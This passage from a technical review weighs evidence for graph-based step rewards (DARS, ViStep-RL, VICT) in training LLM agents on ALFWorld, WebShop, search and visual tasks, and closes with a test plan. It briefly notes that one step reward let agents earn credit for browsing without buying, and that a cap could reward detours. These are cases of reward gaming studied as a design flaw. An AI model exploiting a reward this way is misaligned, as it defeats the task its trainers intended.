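GiGPO got worse after update 200, which accounts for part of the final gap. Comparing the best checkpoint of each run gives a gap of 6.7 points. Each method was trained only once, so nobody knows whether the decline would happen again. The published standard error for DARS at update 500 is 0.0 because four evaluations of the same trained agent each solved 124 games. It doesn't measure variation between training runs.

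An earlier set of runs, stopped at 200 updates, also included plain GRPO. GRPO solved 71.7% of the games, GiGPO 88.7% and DARS 92.0%. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from comparing actions taken from the same state, which requires no graph.

In those runs, DARS gained most on tasks that only require moving an object (15.7 points) and on cleaning tasks (10.6 points). GiGPO remained ahead on heating and cooling tasks, whose subgoal chains are as long as those for cleaning. If the arrows caused the gain, it should be largest where the chains are longest. This objection is weak, though, because each task type has at most a few dozen games.

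### DARS on shopping and search

On WebShop, Chen and colleagues continued training from agents that GiGPO had already trained. DARS raised the success rate of the 1.5B agent from 81.5% to 83.1%, and that of the 7B agent from 84.3% to 88.5%. But both agents had received extra training. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the same starting agents equally long extra training with plain GiGPO and evaluated everything again:

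| Agent | Gain from more GiGPO | Gain from DARS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +2.0 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| 7B | +2.8 | +4.2 | +1.5 |

The last figure comes from unrounded results. Extra training explains the whole gain for the small agent and about two-thirds of the gain for the large one. The large agent's remaining 1.5-point gain persisted across repeated evaluations, but the average task score was 0.2 points lower with DARS, which is within noise.

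When the 1.5B agent trained from scratch, DARS was ahead by 5.6 points at update 100 and 5.0 at update 150. By update 200 the two methods were nearly level, at 74.5% and 74.3%. In this experiment, the step rewards made the agent learn faster but did not improve its final performance. Faster learning is useful if training is expensive, but testing only at update 150 would have wrongly suggested that the step rewards also produced a better final agent.

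For the 7B agent trained from scratch, DARS raised the task score from 85.7 to 87.9, but its success rate was 76.2%, compared with 77.3% for GiGPO. The agent met more of the requested conditions but did not complete more correct purchases, which is a plausible effect of giving credit for each condition.

The search results are also mixed. When training and testing used the same 700 questions, DARS answered 43.1% correctly and GiGPO 38.7%. On new questions, DARS led by 2.1 points, and only with the extra terms that stopped the agent from searching without answering. On the original 700, its lead was 4.9 points where an answer needed several facts and 3.7 where it needed one. A graph of dependent facts should help mainly when an answer needs several facts, so the small difference suggests that much of the benefit came from something else, perhaps better general search habits.

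### The same annotations as a single score

An annotator may help simply because it is a capable model that has read the attempt. Chen and colleagues tested this on written mathematics solutions. They divided each solution into eight blocks, had the annotator mark them, and trained one model with credit for each block. The control used the same graphs and marks but gave each solution one score, based on its final potential.

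| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.48 | 79.17 |
| Single score per solution | 56.90 | 79.13 |
| Credit for each block | 58.23 | 79.50 |

Giving credit for each block added 1.3 points for the smaller model, which exceeds the variation between evaluations (p = 0.002). For the larger model, the difference was 0.4 points and could be due to chance.

This result is less impressive when compared with the first row. Training on the single score left both models slightly worse than before, and the full method's lead over the untrained model was also within noise at both sizes. So the experiment shows that spreading credit over steps was better than combining it into a single score, in a setting where training achieved very little.

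Chen and colleagues also added DARS to two existing methods for mathematics with a Python interpreter. The average score over three checkpoints rose from 61.7% to 63.6% for one method and fell from 62.0% to 61.6% for the other. Each checkpoint's score is uncertain by about five points, so neither change is strong evidence that DARS had an effect.

### A wrong graph on WebShop

The clearest result about the arrows comes from replacing the WebShop graph with a chain. In the chain, a mistake reduces the credit of everything that comes later, whether or not it depends on the mistake. Success fell by 14.2 points. The other runs with the same model and number of updates put that figure in context:

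| Step reward, 1.5B model, 150 updates | Success (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None (GiGPO) | 65.9 | 84.9 |
| Correct graph, changes capped at 0.3 | 63.2 | 79.5 |
| Chain, changes capped at 0.3 | 49.0 | 61.1 |
| Correct graph, no effective cap | 67.7 | 85.8 |

The chain hurt performance much more than the correct graph helped it. With the cap in place, the agent trained on the correct graph did slightly worse than the agent with no graph. The cap can let an agent gain reward by taking a detour, as explained earlier, but Chen and colleagues attribute the harm here to the cap cutting off part of the signal when opening or leaving a product changes several subgoals at once.

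These settings were compared on the same tasks used to report the results, so the 67.7% may somewhat overstate performance. A separate run of the capped graph reached 63.0%, almost the same as the 63.2% in the table. This is one of the few hints about how much DARS results vary between runs, though two runs can agree by chance.

Before developing the graph, the researchers tried a simpler step reward. The annotator found the first mistake in a failed attempt, and every step before it got credit. This beat GiGPO by 3.2 points on ALFWorld, where each task is roughly a chain. On WebShop it lowered the task score by 42 points, because the agent could earn credit for browsing without ever buying anything. These results show that a step reward can suit one environment and ruin training in another, but they come from early experiments under different conditions, so they don't give a precise margin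 for the graph over other step rewards.

### How much to discount dependent work

DARS reduces the credit of subgoals below a broken prerequisite, and the constant λ sets how steeply. At λ = 0 the graph becomes a checklist. At the other extreme, full masking removes the credit entirely. Chen and colleagues trained the small ALFWorld agent at four settings for 150 updates:

| λ | Credit kept one arrow below a break | Success (%) |
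|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.2 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 94.3 |
| 1 | 37% | 91.4 |
| Infinite (full masking) | 0% | 84.2 |

Moderate discounting did best, but each score is the peak of a single run, and one percentage point is about one game. The 1.2-point gap between λ = 0 and λ = 1 could easily be chance. The gap between λ = 0.5 and full masking is ten points, or 13 games, and is less likely to be chance.

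In a separate 200-update comparison, the success rate was 86.0% with λ = 0 and 92.0% with λ = 1. For the 7B model, the rates were 95.2% and 98.6%. Success was higher with discounting in all three comparisons, though the size of the gain varied. In the last two, the checklist (λ = 0) did worse than GiGPO without subgoals, which reached 88.7% and 98.1%.

The size of the 7B effect is a little surprising. Chen and colleagues recomputed the rewards for recorded attempts and found that λ = 0 and λ = 1 gave different rewards in only 2.0% of the 7B agent's attempts, compared with 11.7% of the small agent's. The rule has an effect only when an agent makes a mistake and still has credit for work that depends on it. A few attempts could account for a three-point effect if they contain the errors that matter most, but I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

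### ViStep-RL

The graph's advantage was larger in the main comparison for agents that work through a series of images. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ViStep-RL and with GRPO on final answers, using the same number of attempts and updates. The ViStep-RL agent completed 60.0% of 200 tasks, and the GRPO agent completed 48.5%. For the 3B model, the figures were 20.5% and 15.5%.

Completion here means passing the strict check on evidence. The graph reward trains for this and GRPO does not, so the share of right answers is a fairer test. That share was 67.5% with ViStep-RL and 58.0% with GRPO, a lead of 9.5 points, compared with 11.5 points on completion.

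ViStep-RL also differs from GRPO in how it updates the agent, because it gives each action its own weight. The researchers trained all four combinations:

| Reward | One advantage for the whole attempt | Separate weight for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Graph | 54.0% | 60.0% |

The graph reward adds 5.5 or 6.5 points, and the change of update adds 5.0 or 6.0, so roughly half of the total gain could have been achieved without a graph. In the run in the top right cell, only the final answer earned any reward, so training ignored every earlier action. Oddly, this worked better than spreading the reward for the final result over the whole attempt, which may point to a problem with the baseline.

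ViStep-RL's 11.5-point gain over GRPO is 23 of the 200 tasks. Chen and colleagues found that ViStep-RL and the agent before reinforcement learning had different results on 37 tasks. If ViStep-RL and GRPO differed on about as many, a net gain of 23 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The graph's own contribution, 11 or 13 tasks, would be borderline significant, with p-values of about 0.10 and 0.05.

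### Counting the ViStep-RL ablations

The tests of the graph itself used the 3B model and 500 tasks. Converted from percentages to tasks, the results are:

| Training reward | Tasks completed out of 500 | Difference from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 129 | |
| No prerequisite gates | 126 | −3 |
| Random graph | 123 | −6 |
| No reward for progress | 119 | −10 |
| No gate on the final answer only | 117 | −12 |
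| Cumulative reward | 113 | −16 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues report p = 0.0113 for it, which is consistent with 26 tasks that only the full method completed and 10 that only the cumulative version completed. If the other pairs of agents also disagreed on about 36 tasks, p would fall below 0.05 only with a net difference of at least 14 tasks. A difference of 12 would give p = 0.07, and a difference of 6 would give p = 0.41.

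The experiment supports rewarding changes in progress rather than the whole potential at every step, as the theory predicts. It does not show that the correct graph beats a random one, or that gating helps. Using the progress reward is not clearly better than leaving it out, although a true benefit of two points would be easy to miss with 500 tasks.

On a separate set of 200 tasks, the full method completed 31, each of the two versions with gates removed completed 29, and the cumulative version completed 24. This is the same order as on the first test, which is some evidence that the differences are real. But both tests used the same trained agents, so an agent that turned out better by chance in training would have an advantage on both.

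### VICT

Li and colleagues ran VICT with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. The table compares it with the published alternatives they selected, using 7B models:

| Method | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| Best other method | 91.4 | 76.2 |
| VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 |

With 1.5B models, VICT reached 91.0% and 81.7%, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. An 8B model trained with VICT also did better than the strongest alternative on simulated customer service, scoring 56.6% against 51.3% on retail tasks and 45.1% against 40.0% on airline tasks.

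The baselines may be too low. VICT was trained for 300 updates, but the GRPO and GiGPO figures match, down to the standard deviations, those that Feng and colleagues published for 150 updates. When the DARS researchers trained GiGPO themselves, their 7B agent solved 96.7% of ALFWorld games after 280 updates, more than VICT. On WebShop it solved 77.3% of tasks after 250 updates, still well below VICT's 83.6%. The test tasks differed, so I can't rank the methods from these figures, but they make me more confident in the WebShop gain than in the ALFWorld one.

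The ablations reveal more, because they keep the same conditions and change only how credit reaches the actions:

| Credit rule, 7B models | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 |
| No selection of the conditions that decided the result | 90.4 | 80.1 |
| No evidence links between conditions and actions | 89.2 | 78.7 |
| Reward for every condition met | 88.6 | 78.2 |
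| Credit to the nearest related action | 88.0 | 77.1 |
| Credit to final actions only | 86.1 | 75.4 |
| Shuffled links | 79.4 | 67.3 |

With its links shuffled, VICT keeps only 1.8 points of its 16.1-point gain over GRPO on ALFWorld, and 1.2 points of its 17.5-point gain on WebShop. This is strong evidence that credit must go to the right actions. Rewarding every condition, which is close to using a checklist, achieves about two-thirds of the full gain.

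None of these controls tests the prerequisite arrows on their own. The links in VICT join actions to conditions, and its selection step uses dependencies as only one of several constraints. VICT therefore provides a lot of evidence about where credit should go, but little about whether a subgoal needs the right prerequisites.

*GraphThink* (2026) tests arrows more directly, in a planner for household tasks. Removing its reward for arrows hurt performance more than removing its reward for nodes. But its arrows represent allowed transitions from one subtask to the next, not prerequisites, so the result supports rewarding a feasible order, which is a different use of a graph.

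### Why did full masking fail in one method and not the other?

In DARS, removing all credit for subgoals below a broken prerequisite gave the worst result of the four settings. ViStep-RL uses gates that always remove such credit, yet its agents completed 129 tasks with the gates and 126 without them. The difference between the two papers has several possible explanations, and no experiment has shown which is right.

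Under full masking, wrongly marking one prerequisite as unmet removes all credit for the subgoals that depend on it, and the DARS annotator was only moderately consistent about which subgoals were broken. ViStep-RL's evidence-checking program should make fewer such mistakes. Hard gates also performed poorly in the GEAR experiments when the judge was uncertain.

I find redundancy the most convincing explanation for why the gates made so little difference in ViStep-RL. Every arrow in its graph also appears as a condition within the later subgoal, so a note with missing evidence fails its own check even without the gates. In DARS, a selected size counts as met on its own evidence even when the product is wrong, so only the discount connects the two. But redundancy doesn't explain why masking did harm in DARS.

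Full masking gives the agent no credit for skills such as selecting the right size when it uses them on the wrong product. The ViStep-RL agents had already learned from examples, so losing this credit may have hurt them less.

The full-masking result may be due to chance, since it comes from one run. DARS agents trained with λ = 0 scored 90.2% in one experiment and 86.0% in another with a different annotator and more updates, so 84.2% is not far outside the usual range.

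A fairly small experiment could test the first explanation. In an environment where a program can read the true state, one could corrupt 0%, 10% or 20% of the marks and train with λ = 0, λ = 0.5 and full masking at each level. If annotation errors are the cause, full masking should catch up when the marks are perfect. To test the second explanation, one could remove the citation requirements from the subgoals in ViStep-RL and compare training with and without gates.

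### How far the results reach

The agents in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may need less help finding good steps. The 7B results on ALFWorld hint at this, but scores near 100% leave too little room for improvement to tell whether the graph still helps. The tasks also had clear subgoals. Graphs for open-ended work would probably contain more doubtful arrows, and the WebShop chain shows how much harm those can do.

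Most of the DARS and ViStep-RL comparisons use one training run per version. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs differing only in random seed was about twice the variation from sampling test questions. The p-values for DARS and ViStep-RL account only for variation from evaluation, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even three runs per version help a good deal. *DAGent* (2026) reports three seeds for each version of a research agent, and its preferred method won with every seed.

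There is also little evidence about how the agents' behavior differs. Chen and colleagues compared 209 pairs of attempts at household tasks in which both the DARS agent and the GiGPO agent succeeded. The DARS agent picked up a wrong object once and the GiGPO agent did so ten times, though those ten came from only five games. An agent trained with RLOO, another method without a graph, never picked up a wrong object in a separate comparison with DARS.

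Across all 36 paired attempts at tasks with two objects, the DARS agent went on to fetch the second object in 33 and the GiGPO agent in 31. A single example can make the difference look larger. In one game with two pillows, the DARS agent fetched both in 13 actions, while the GiGPO agent tried ten times to take a pillow from a table where there was none.

### A test plan

The plan below uses the lotion task and others like it, but it would work for any environment with a reliable final check.

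1. **Fix the rules first.** Write down the main measure, the number of updates, the checkpoint to report and the smallest improvement that would justify the work. Use success on unseen tasks as the main measure, because a score based on the graph favors agents trained on it. Set aside separate tasks for choosing settings.

2. **Recompute rewards on recorded attempts.** Apply the graph, the checklist and a wrong graph to the same marks and count how many attempts get different rewards. This costs almost nothing. If the arrows change 2% of attempts, a small experiment is unlikely to detect their effect.

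3. **Train five versions.** They should share everything except the reward:
   - the final result only, with extra attempts to match the cost of annotation
   - the final result plus one score for the graph's final potential
   - a checklist with step rewards and no arrows
   - the full graph
   - a counterfeit graph

A good fake of the lotion graph makes size and scent depend on price instead of product type, so that every subgoal has as many prerequisites as it does in the real graph. If the budget allows a sixth version, a chain is a good choice.

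4. **Estimate how many runs are needed.** Train the first and fourth versions with three seeds each and calculate the standard deviation between runs of the same version. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, the number of runs per version is roughly

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

   where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect, both in percentage points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives 16 runs for a 5-point gain and about a hundred for a 2-point gain, which corresponds to a σ of about 5. With a σ of 2.5, four runs would be enough for 5 points and 25 for 2 points. Three pilot runs give only a rough estimate of σ, so it is wise to round up.

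5. **Evaluate at several points in training.** Use the same test tasks for every version, and report all the checkpoints as well as the one chosen in advance. This separates faster learning from a better final agent.

6. **Measure behavior that the reward doesn't cover.** For shopping, count purchases of the wrong product type, selections that the agent made and then lost, and attempts that ended without a purchase. Have people read a random sample of attempts without knowing which version produced them.

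7. **Compare the versions in order.** Treat each training run as one observation, since repeated evaluations of one agent do not replace new runs. Report the range of differences that the data allow, because a wide range that includes zero means only that the test was too small.

| If the full graph does no better than... | Then a sensible choice is to... |
|---|---|
| the final result with extra attempts | drop the annotations and run more attempts |
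| a single score for the final potential | give partial credit at the end only |
| the checklist | keep the subgoals and remove the arrows |
| the counterfeit graph | stop refining the arrows, and check whether they are needed at all |

If the budget covers only six runs, three of the outcome-only version and three of the full graph would show whether the graph helps, which is the question that matters most in practice. If the graph does better, the checklist should be tested next because it is the easiest version to maintain.
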